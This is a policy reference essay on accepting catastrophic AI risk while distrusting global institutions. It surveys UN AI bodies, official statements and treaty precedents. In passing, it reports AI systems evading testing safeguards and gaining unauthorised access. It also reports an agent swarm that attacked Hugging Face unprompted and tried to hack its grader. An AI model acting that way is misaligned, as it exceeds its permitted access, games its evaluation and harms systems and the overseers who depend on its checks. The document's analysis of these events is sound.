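# Accepting catastrophic AI risk while distrusting global institutions to manage it

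## What the position claims and which institutions it rejects

Many scientists, executives and heads of government now think that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could cause a catastrophe. They fear mass death or a lasting loss of human control through misuse, accident, AI that acts against human intent, or war. Some of them want the United Nations or a new worldwide treaty to manage that danger. Others share the fear but reject this approach because they expect a body that admits every state to do the job badly. They would rather give the job to fewer parties, whether a group of allies, a single government, or rivals who strike a limited deal.

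### Three separate claims

The position joins three claims that people often argue for as if they were one:

1. Frontier AI could be catastrophic.
2. Global institutions would manage that danger badly. (A global institution is a body open to all or nearly all states, such as a UN agency or the organisation that a worldwide treaty sets up.)
3. Some narrower arrangement would do better.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't settle the other two. If an AI agent breaks out of its test environment, that is a reason to worry about AI but not to prefer NATO to the UN. The collapse of a treaty conference is a reason to doubt such conferences, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous the models are.

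Many people who accept the danger still want global institutions. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026 that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI. The risks he had in mind were catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems, according to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. In October, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were among about 400 scientists who asked for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI with advanced hacking skills and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* from the Singapore broadcaster CNA.

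People who do not fear an AI catastrophe can also doubt global control. Donald Trump denounced any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), and has called claims about AI risk a "hoax", as the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* noted. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, has doubts from the opposite political direction. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he objects that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He thinks society is losing control of the firms, not of the technology. Rather than wait for a treaty, he would have the European Union and the US government enforce their existing laws, with prison terms for executives if necessary.

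People can trust a narrower arrangement without having a low opinion of the UN. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the bloc's AI Act is sufficient to address risks from rogue AI systems. Less than three weeks earlier, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had signed a call to explore a new international institution.

People most often overlook the view that AI is dangerous and that neither global institutions nor any alternative would manage it. This pessimism rests on treating AI as what writers on the subject call a weakest-link risk, one whose size depends mainly on the least careful actor. If a single reckless developer can cause a catastrophe, strict rules among careful states do little to prevent it, and a slow, weak global body that includes the reckless actor might still work better than an excellent club that leaves it out. A list of the UN's failings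 therefore cannot show that narrower arrangements would do better, because that also depends on how each of them would reach the actor most likely to cause the harm.

"Narrow" is also ambiguous. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the same Security Council meeting that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people manage it poorly (quoted in AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Among other things, he proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such an agreement is narrow in subject but worldwide in membership. Supporters of the position described here usually want broad cooperation among a few members, though more modest versions involve only a few members and a short list of topics.

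### The vocabulary of the dispute

People who distrust global institutions raise four objections. The first is gridlock, in which an institution fails to decide in time because too many members can block a decision. The second is capture, in which members, in this debate usually authoritarian governments, gain control of an institution's posts, texts or votes and use them for their own ends. The third is that institutions adopt lowest-common-denominator rules, which are no stricter than the least willing member will accept. The fourth is that international bodies lack the technical competence to judge frontier models.

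The gridlock objection is that an institution cannot act, and the capture objection is that it acts for the wrong people. Both can be true of one body at different times, but letting a majority decide, which is the cure for gridlock, makes capture easier. A critic who fears both equally should therefore explain which is more likely for AI.

One alternative to global institutions is an allied coalition, a group of chosen states that share technology and rules and deny both to outsiders. Another is a national project, in which one government leads or tightly directs frontier AI development. Advocates of a national project often rely on a lead, which is how many months the front-runner is ahead of its nearest rival. Some would use part of that lead for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

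### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The newest UN bodies for AI are the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN presents as the first global scientific body on AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both come from the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments that governments adopted at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), adopted as resolution 79/325 on 26 August, sets out their mandates in detail.

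The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their governments. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees may not serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel's main task is to synthesise existing research into one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a risk but cannot tell governments what to do about it. Members may also write thematic briefs. One brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control, came out in September 2026, and Secretary-General António Guterres invited experts from frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes to engage with the panel on such matters, according to the Emirates news agency WAM in *Guterres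 welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel's staff support must come from existing UN resources.

The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies and civil society, lasting up to two days and held alternately in Geneva and New York alongside another UN event. Participants hear the panel's report and discuss prescribed subjects, including safe and trustworthy systems, open-source models, human rights and the gap in computing capacity between rich and poor countries. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, then write a summary. For the second Dialogue, in 2027, the co-chairs are also to consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. At that review, in the session that opens in September 2027, the Assembly may also decide whether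 the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI. In the second revision of the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" only described the Compact. By the fourth revision, dated 17 July 2025, negotiators had applied it to everything the panel and the Dialogue do, and the wording stayed in the final resolution. War is one of the routes to catastrophe, so the mandate excludes part of the danger.

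The resolution does not let either body demand a model for testing, inspect a data centre, fine a company or order a developer to stop training. The panel is therefore not an example of UN over-regulation. Its failure to restrain the laboratories also does not show that a global body with real powers would fail, because governments have given it none. Evidence on that question has to come from older institutions in other fields that have real powers and have used them well or badly.

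### The September 2026 call

On 21 September 2026, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a declaration at UN headquarters, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories grant that the technology could do much good, but point to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The list extends beyond Western democracies, with Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye, Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates joining countries such as Germany, Canada, Spain and Australia. A day later, the signatories represented 21 countries and the Commission, according to Stanciuc's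 *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

The signatories ask something of three groups:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
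- UN member states should start from the mechanisms they already have and "explore creating an international institution" that could write standards, make it possible to check compliance, and call governments together once AI models pass certain thresholds of capability.

Only the last of these points towards a global institution with any authority, and the wording there is only to "explore". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the declaration is not binding, creates no agency, names no thresholds and sets up no compulsory testing regime. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that it does not openly ask for a slowdown either. Støre came closer to that in his own remarks, arguing in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) that development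 of the most advanced models must go at a speed that lets people keep control of it. His model for the institution is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The declaration's wording matters less than which countries did not sign it. The United States and China, where the leading developers are, did not sign at the launch. Neither did Britain, France or Russia, so the declaration began without any permanent member of the Security Council.

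In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French president Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the initiative lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

### How global bodies reach decisions

A global institution's decision rules largely determine whether it could do more than advise. The four relevant rules differ in who can block a decision and whether it is binding.

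A text passes by consensus when no member objects strongly enough to force a vote. This is weaker than unanimity, since a government that dislikes a text can stay silent. The UN General Assembly recorded resolution 79/325 as "Adopted without vote". Reaching that consensus took months of negotiation (Mishra and Manger, 2025, *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*). The Assembly uses consensus by custom, so a state that objects only triggers a vote. Consensus is the formal rule in some other bodies, including the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where one state's refusal can block a decision.

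Majority voting removes that power to block. Each of the Assembly's 193 members has one vote, whatever its size. Most questions need a simple majority, but those the UN Charter classes as important, such as recommendations on peace and security, need two thirds. Both thresholds count only votes for and against, not abstentions. The Assembly voted to appoint the scientific panel in February 2026, over US objections. Ukraine abstained because the list included a Russian expert, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

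A closer vote followed in November, when an Assembly committee approved, by 79 to 57, a Russian draft on supporting the panel and the Dialogue. China, India and Brazil voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), which draws on Russian agency copy and counts 42 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) counts 47 and describes the objections. The United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies, the European Union thought it prejudged a separate UN process, and Canada's complaints were mainly procedural. Norway also voted against it, two months after its prime minister had launched the September call, so opposing this text did not necessarily mean opposing a UN role in AI.

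The winning side had 58% of the votes cast and 41% of the membership. A coalition of that size can pass a text over the opposition of the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, but it cannot force the US government to act, because Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. The full Assembly also still had to take up the draft in December.

The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, and it can back them with sanctions or force. A decision needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it unless it is procedural. Either China or the United States could therefore block a binding measure on AI alone. At the Council's September meeting on AI, the Chinese side called for restrictions and close cooperation, while the American representative opposed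 global governance of AI altogether, as the Russian technology site CNews reported in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

Treaties can bypass the Council, but states must ratify them, which means formally accepting them as binding, usually after parliament approves. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must consent. A state that signs a treaty without ratifying it remains largely free of its obligations, and some treaties take effect only once a fixed list of states has ratified them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, the standard cautionary example, requires ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force. The United States had signed but not ratified it when the Finnish Institute of International Affairs reviewed the field in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), and Russia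 withdrew its ratification in 2023.

An AI counterpart to the IAEA would face the same hurdle. States admit IAEA inspectors because they have accepted agreements that require it, and an AI institution with verification powers would need similar consent from the United States and China. In September, neither government signed a document that only asked states to explore the idea.

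## Who accepts the danger and who only rejects the rules

An AI verification body would need the consent of the United States more than that of any other government, but U.S. officials publicly rejected global governance of AI at least seven times between September 2025 and November 2026. Most of these officials hold only part of the position this reference describes.

This section sorts people by what they have said about each of the three claims and by their reasons. Someone who fears a catastrophe and distrusts the UN expects a global body to fail at restraining developers, while American officials mostly object that it would succeed. Both oppose the same treaty, but they would disagree about much else, including whether anyone should restrain developers at all.

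### Amodei puts a coalition first and the world later

Dario Amodei of Anthropic comes closest to making all three claims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it, and they also tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions "could have caused catastrophic damage". He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of harm. That harm alone would fall short of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, but he expects the scale of damage to keep growing if safeguards don't improve. In the same month, he told the Security Council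 that badly managed AI could threaten humanity as a whole.

Amodei had set out his preferred arrangement in a June 2026 essay on AI policy. In it, he compares AI with nuclear weapons and suspects it may matter more. He writes that a country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He therefore proposes that democracies form a coalition, share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition would not be a supranational regulator either.

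His order of preference is clear, and it doesn't rule out a global agreement. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and then admit less natural partners who meet its standards. "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join", he writes. The September essay has a similar order, in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's.
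2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei adds that the steps need not come strictly in this order. The narrow worldwide agreements he proposed to the Security Council belong to the third step, and he proposed them when the second was far from complete.

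He fits least well with the second claim, that global institutions would manage the danger badly. His reasons for starting with democracies concern rivals and power. He worries that authoritarian governments would use AI for repression, and that nobody could be sure they were keeping their promises. He also insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His company, Anthropic, made a similar case in May in *2028* (2026), which called it essential for the US and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. These arguments would weaken if China became a democracy, but they would stand even if the UN were fast, honest and expert.

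Anthropic has not given up on international summits either. It called the February 2025 AI summit in Paris a missed opportunity and wanted the next summit to take up the issues that Paris had neglected. Amodei distrusts global institutions only mildly, in that he doubts what a deal with authoritarian states could achieve at present.

Amodei has changed his mind about how fast AI should be developed. He thought that calls in 2023 to pause AI made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By September 2026 he wanted developers to slow down, and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In November, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of the risk depends on choices made by the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he proposed principles for legislation.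 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in September that he agreed about the need to pace the frontier. His agreement is some evidence that he accepts the danger, but it doesn't show what he thinks of the UN.

### The same fear, other conclusions

In a June 2026 reply to Amodei, the Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation, accepts his account of the danger but rejects his remedy. It grants that he "has the scale of the challenge right", but argues that if the risks are that large, governance cannot be limited to one coalition. The institute wants the General Assembly to open a process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability. States most exposed to biological and cyber attack would have a central part in setting the testing standards. A body whose legitimacy extends beyond any single coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where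 necessary.

This is the weakest-link argument used against coalitions. Amodei's partial answer is that denying chips to outsiders may keep the most reckless of them from building dangerous models. Whether that works depends on supply chains and on how far behind the outsiders are. The two sides also disagree on how long the world can wait for a coalition to expand. If the danger is six to twelve months away, expanding it "eventually" may be too late, but a General Assembly process is unlikely to be quick either.

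Among other writers who fear advanced AI, Leopold Aschenbrenner favours a national project, Philip Zelikow and his co-authors at the Hoover Institution favour a coalition of allies, and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang favour deterrence between rivals. These preferences are relevant only to the third claim, since a person might choose deterrence simply because no treaty is available.

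The investor Peter Thiel fears a world state that nobody could refuse, which is a different kind of distrust from worrying that gridlock and weak rules will make global institutions do too little. Someone with Thiel's fear would find a competent global regulator more alarming than a feeble one, and might even be relieved by a record of UN failures. Much of the American government's language is closer to Thiel's worry than to Amodei's.

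### Kratsios and the case against control

The clearest official rejection came on 24 September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, addressed the Security Council. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", he said, and he included global governance of AI in that rejection. He also listed "so-called existential risk" with social equity and "climate catastrophism" among the "ideological fixations" that he said endanger progress. These quotations come from a United Nations transcript produced by software.

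In the same speech, Kratsios warned that improper use of AI can erode deterrence, create instability and strengthen systems of political control. The first two could lead to war. But he also said that broad over-regulation encourages centralisation, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". On this view, a global regulator could itself lead to disaster. Amodei shares some of this worry, since he doubts that anyone can safely entrust AI entirely to either governments or companies. But he wants checks on both as well as limits on the technology, while Kratsios treats the fear of losing control of AI as a mistake.

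Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February. He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance keeps up "a general atmosphere of fear", and said that policies built around "speculative risks" entrench established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks the world failed to use properly for decades because of fear. The Norwegian prime minister, by contrast, later looked to the nuclear field for a model regulator.

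In New Delhi, Kratsios told governments not to join international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". No redesign of an institution would win him over, because that rules out institutions with powers as well as those without them. Somebody who expects a catastrophe might accept the loss of sovereignty if the body worked, but Kratsios doesn't expect one, so he sees no reason to.

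He proposed national rules instead of global ones, saying that AI governance "must be local". The US government would also help other countries finance and adopt American systems. He accepted that the public needs some protection and mentioned laws covering children, workers and intellectual property. These measures have little to do with catastrophe, so the national rules he supports are mainly for something other than preventing it.

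### The rest of the administration

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*. Later that year, the U.S. government told the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament, that efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies were "counterproductive". It also argued that military AI would reduce unintended harm in war and increase confidence in arms control agreements.

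The AI Action Plan, the strategy the White House published in July 2025, criticizes how institutions perform in practice. It supports cooperation among like-minded nations but objects that too many international efforts promote burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. It adds that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). Someone who feared an AI catastrophe could use this capture objection without accepting the rest of the plan. But the example concerns surveillance standards, so it bears only indirectly on bodies that would oversee frontier models.

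Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, was the most open to cooperation. He said in early June 2026 that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but that coordination with other countries might help with cyber threats, risks to physical infrastructure, and deepfakes. He called these "real-world harms", which suggests that he thinks other feared harms are not real. An attack on a power grid could be catastrophic, though, so his concerns partly overlap with those of people who fear loss of control. Helberg said the administration had not yet decided what to do. The next day Trump signed an order asking companies to let the federal government review their models before release for cybersecurity and national-security risks. Participation is voluntary, but the request suggests that the administration sees some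 danger.

On 25 June Helberg spoke mainly about growth at the second summit of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on technology supply chains. He said governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" rather than primarily through restriction. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau was blunter at the same event. "We must dispel the myth of AI global governance", he said, naming the UN and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation as places where people imagine it developing (Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). China proposed the second body. President Xi Jinping promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025 as a way to set rules and make AI a "public good", and Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its home, according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025).

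Landau grouped a UN process open to everyone with an organisation sponsored by Beijing, treating them as the same sort of thing. A critic who thinks China is already capturing the UN might defend that. Landau instead credited American success to private companies and said that no state-directed rival could keep pace, an argument that would apply equally to a harmless technology.

### Trump's "bad elements"

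Donald Trump's remarks on the danger of AI are mixed. In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and compared people who warn about it with those who warn about climate change, saying they now claim that "AI is going to kill us all" and that robots will attack. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports that he also acknowledged that every major technology brings challenges. In the same address, he also rejected the idea of a global government and promised to oppose global taxes, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026).

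Two months later, on 19 November, he told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen that the technology is "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", and that people must manage those very carefully. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that he immediately went on to oppose "any form of globalist regulation". The longer account in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* does not make clear whether he meant runaway agents, bioweapons or something milder.

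These remarks are too thin to show that Trump accepts the first claim. They favour caution slightly more than his jokes in New York did, but he has often dismissed the alarm, once as a "hoax", and one sentence in Shenzhen shouldn't outweigh that. His opposition to global rules did not change. In Shenzhen he said they would "stifle" the technology, which is a worry about lost benefits. He did not argue there that the UN would be too slow or too weak to deal with the bad elements.

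Trump has been more willing to deal with a single rival. Gulf News reported in September that Washington and Beijing were discussing a communication channel for AI concerns before a summit between Trump and Xi. Such talks could reflect the view that narrower arrangements work better, or they could be ordinary diplomacy between two large powers.

### Washington changed its mind

The American refusal is recent. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how US policy changed. During Trump's first term, the United States endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Under Joe Biden, it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and in 2024 it led a General Assembly resolution on AI and joined the Council of Europe's AI treaty.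 In early 2025 it declined to sign even the nonbinding declaration of the Paris summit, and in September it rejected global governance outright.

In August 2025 the United States did not block the consensus on the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. Four weeks later Kratsios was at the Security Council, where, according to CSIS, the United States was the only country to push back.

The new bodies had not yet started work, so those four weeks gave little evidence that global institutions were failing at AI. CSIS attributes the refusal to three beliefs in the administration: that international rules hold back innovation, that they impede the spread of American values, and that large-scale existential risks are doubtful. The first and third are close to the opposite of what a worried critic of the UN believes, so the reversal is poor evidence about institutions. But it matters to anyone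 designing one, because a body that depends on American membership could gain or lose it with an election.

### Officials outside the United States

Britain looks like the most promising candidate abroad for accepting the danger while distrusting global institutions, but its ministers' statements point away from distrust. It refused to sign the Paris declaration of 2025, did not sign the call for control of frontier AI in September 2026, and runs its own AI Security Institute. A government can refuse a text, however, because it finds it too strong, too weak or irrelevant. At the Security Council in September 2025, David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, plainly accepted the danger and did not say that the UN would handle it badly. He said that superintelligence was "on the horizon" and warned of new chemical and biological weapons, miscalculation and unintended escalation. He then told the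 members that "here at the United Nations, we must ensure AI strengthens peace and security", and reminded them that Britain had first brought the subject to the Council two years before.

Britain's actions fit the position better than its speeches do. On 15 November 2026 it joined the San Francisco Declaration, which covers the protection of sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains, along with the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. But Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had also signed the September call to explore an international institution, so they evidently see no contradiction between a small coalition for supply chains and a worldwide body for safety. Membership in an allied coalition is therefore weak evidence that a government distrusts global institutions.

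Other speakers at the 2025 Council meeting combined fear of AI with support for the UN. Greek prime minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis said that "malign actors are racing ahead" and that "we too" must invest responsibly in defensive uses of AI. He also gave the UN a "historic responsibility" for the subject, though the same warning could have supported relying on national strength or on allies. The Russian delegate warned that racing to advance an uncontrolled technology could pose an existential risk to humanity, and China's vice foreign minister wanted the UN to play the central role in governing AI. Such statements may be sincere or tactical. CSIS thinks Beijing sees UN-based governance as a chance to blunt American leadership.

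None of these officials both accepts the danger and says that global institutions would manage it badly. Such officials may be hard to find because ministers who fear AI and depend on other countries to control it have little to gain from criticizing the forum where they meet, and would not voice private doubts about the UN in a speech to it.

The table gives the statements on which each classification rests.

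| Who | Frontier AI could be catastrophic | Global institutions would manage it badly | A narrower arrangement would do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Yes. Rogue agents "could have caused catastrophic damage" (September 2026) | In part. Coordinate with authoritarian states as far as possible; compliance is hard to verify (September 2026) | Yes, as a start. A coalition of democracies that others can join (June 2026) |
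| Toda Peace Institute | Yes (June 2026) | No. Wants a UN process on verification (June 2026) | No. A coalition leaves too much out (June 2026) |
| Michael Kratsios, White House | Mostly no. "So-called existential risk" (September 2025); "speculative risks" (February 2026) | Rejects them as symbolic or a threat to sovereignty (February 2026) | Yes, for prosperity. National rules and American exports (February 2026) |
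| Jacob Helberg, State Department | In part. "Real-world harms" such as cyber attacks (June 2026) | "Highly skeptical" (June 2026) | Yes, for growth. Partnerships of free-market economies (June 2026) |
| Donald Trump | Mostly no. Mocks the alarm (September 2026); "bad elements" (November 2026) | Rejects them as a "globalist scheme" (September 2026) | American leadership (November 2026) |
| David Lammy, Britain | Yes. New weapons and unintended escalation (September 2025) | No. Wants to act through the UN (September 2025) | No such claim; praises Britain's own institute (September 2025) |

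Helberg is the hardest to place. If "real-world harms" came to include AI agents that attack infrastructure without orders, he would be close to the full position without having to become less sceptical of supranational bodies.

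## Gridlock and the speed of negotiation

How much gridlock matters depends on how soon the danger arrives. A treaty that takes ten years would still be worth having if the catastrophe were thirty years away, but it would be useless against the swarm that Amodei fears within six to twelve months. The objection therefore holds only if global negotiations are slow and AI moves too fast to wait for them. Many past negotiations were slow, but the United States sometimes held them up, and its officials now dismiss global efforts on AI as symbolic.

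### Where a negotiation gets stuck

A worldwide treaty has to get through five stages, and governments can stop it at any of them.

1. Governments agree on a mandate, which fixes the subject, the forum and the voting rule. A state that fears the result can refuse, or demand that its own topics go in as the price of its consent.
2. A chair gathers the proposals into one draft and puts disputed words in square brackets. Drafts tend to grow before they shrink.
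3. The members adopt the text. Under a consensus rule any one of them can block it, and because everybody knows this, the concessions start long before the final session.
4. Each government takes the text home for ratification, where a parliament that had no part in the bargaining may turn it down.
5. The treaty enters into force once enough states, or certain named states, have ratified it.

A treaty can also stall between stages. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but they still had to negotiate an annex on what countries should receive in return for sharing samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. A seventh meeting on the annex ended without consensus in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Richer countries wanted anonymous access to the sequences,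 which would leave poorer ones with no guarantee of the resulting vaccines. Governments cannot sign or ratify the agreement until negotiators finish the annex.

### The Baruch Plan and the veto

The first attempt at worldwide control of a catastrophic technology failed over veto power. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, speaking for the United States, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

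Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would ban and destroy atomic weapons first, work out controls afterwards, and keep the veto. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where Moscow could veto it. Talks continued without agreement until 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

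The Soviet Union blocked the plan, but the American terms were hard for it to accept. Inspectors would have gone through Soviet territory while the United States remained the only country that knew how to build a bomb. Dean Acheson, whose State Department committee had prepared the original scheme, opposed adding the veto clause. An AI front-runner that asked its rival to accept inspections while keeping its own lead would face much the same difficulty.

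The plan failed because the two governments disagreed about who should give up what first, not because negotiations were slow. The commission took less than seven months to reach its vote, and a faster forum would only have exposed the disagreement sooner.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no means of verification. In 1991, other governments proposed negotiations to strengthen it, but the United States blocked them and accepted only a technical study (Ward, *The BWC Protocol*, 2004). The Clinton administration reversed that position, and in September 1994 the members agreed on a mandate to negotiate.

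The negotiators reached consensus on the mandate by accepting demands that brought their worst disputes into the talks from the start. Russia insisted on including definitions of key terms. Ward thinks it wanted legal cover for illicit work, since it later proposed quantities of pathogens below which a laboratory would count as compliant. Developing countries insisted on including trade and scientific cooperation, which Iran and others then used to attack Western export controls.

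The talks began in 1995 and took six and a half years. They produced a heavily bracketed 343-page draft, which the chairman, Tibor Tóth, replaced with a 218-page compromise. In late July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported using his text as the basis for a final decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*.

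On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said his government could not support the text "even with changes". In his speech, published as the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued that thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites might be relevant, that their number kept changing, and that inspectors would spend most of their time in the countries least likely to cheat. He thought the visits would endanger commercial and military secrets without catching anyone. He also doubted that the Senate would ratify the result, so the prospect of failure at the fourth stage, ratification, helped to defeat the text at the third.

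Most delegations saw no point in continuing without the United States. Whitehair and Brugger write in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the delegations could not even agree on a report of their work, because they disagreed about whether to blame Washington.

Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway, since Russia, Iran, China and others would have withheld consent until they got their way. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the session, reported suspicion among diplomats that some delegations had praised the text only because they expected the Americans to reject it. But Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in Clinton's White House, wrote that his administration would have embraced the protocol. Ward has good evidence that serious disputes remained, but nobody can know whether the other states would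 have held out. The American refusal came first and was enough by itself to end the talks. The Toda Peace Institute concludes from the episode that governments should start designing verification early because it is so difficult.

### Consensus in Geneva

The Conference on Disarmament, a separate body of 65 states, has also struggled with the consensus rule. It negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but India refused to accept the text in August 1996. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to 3. The treaty still cannot enter into force until all the states it names, including India, have ratified it.

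The conference has not concluded a treaty since. In the early 2000s China and Russia wanted talks on weapons in space, but the United States refused. In May 2009 the members finally agreed on a programme that included negotiating a ban on the production of nuclear material for weapons. Pakistan then blocked the work from starting, because a ban would have left India with the larger stockpile.

The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little or no human control, are the closest precedent for AI. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and also works by consensus. In November 2018, the members agreed only to keep talking, with no clear objective and less meeting time, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018), which campaigns for a ban. *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare,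 2022) reports that the December 2021 review conference ended without a conclusive agreement after eight years of discussion. Amnesty International UK named Russia and the United States as the main opponents that year.

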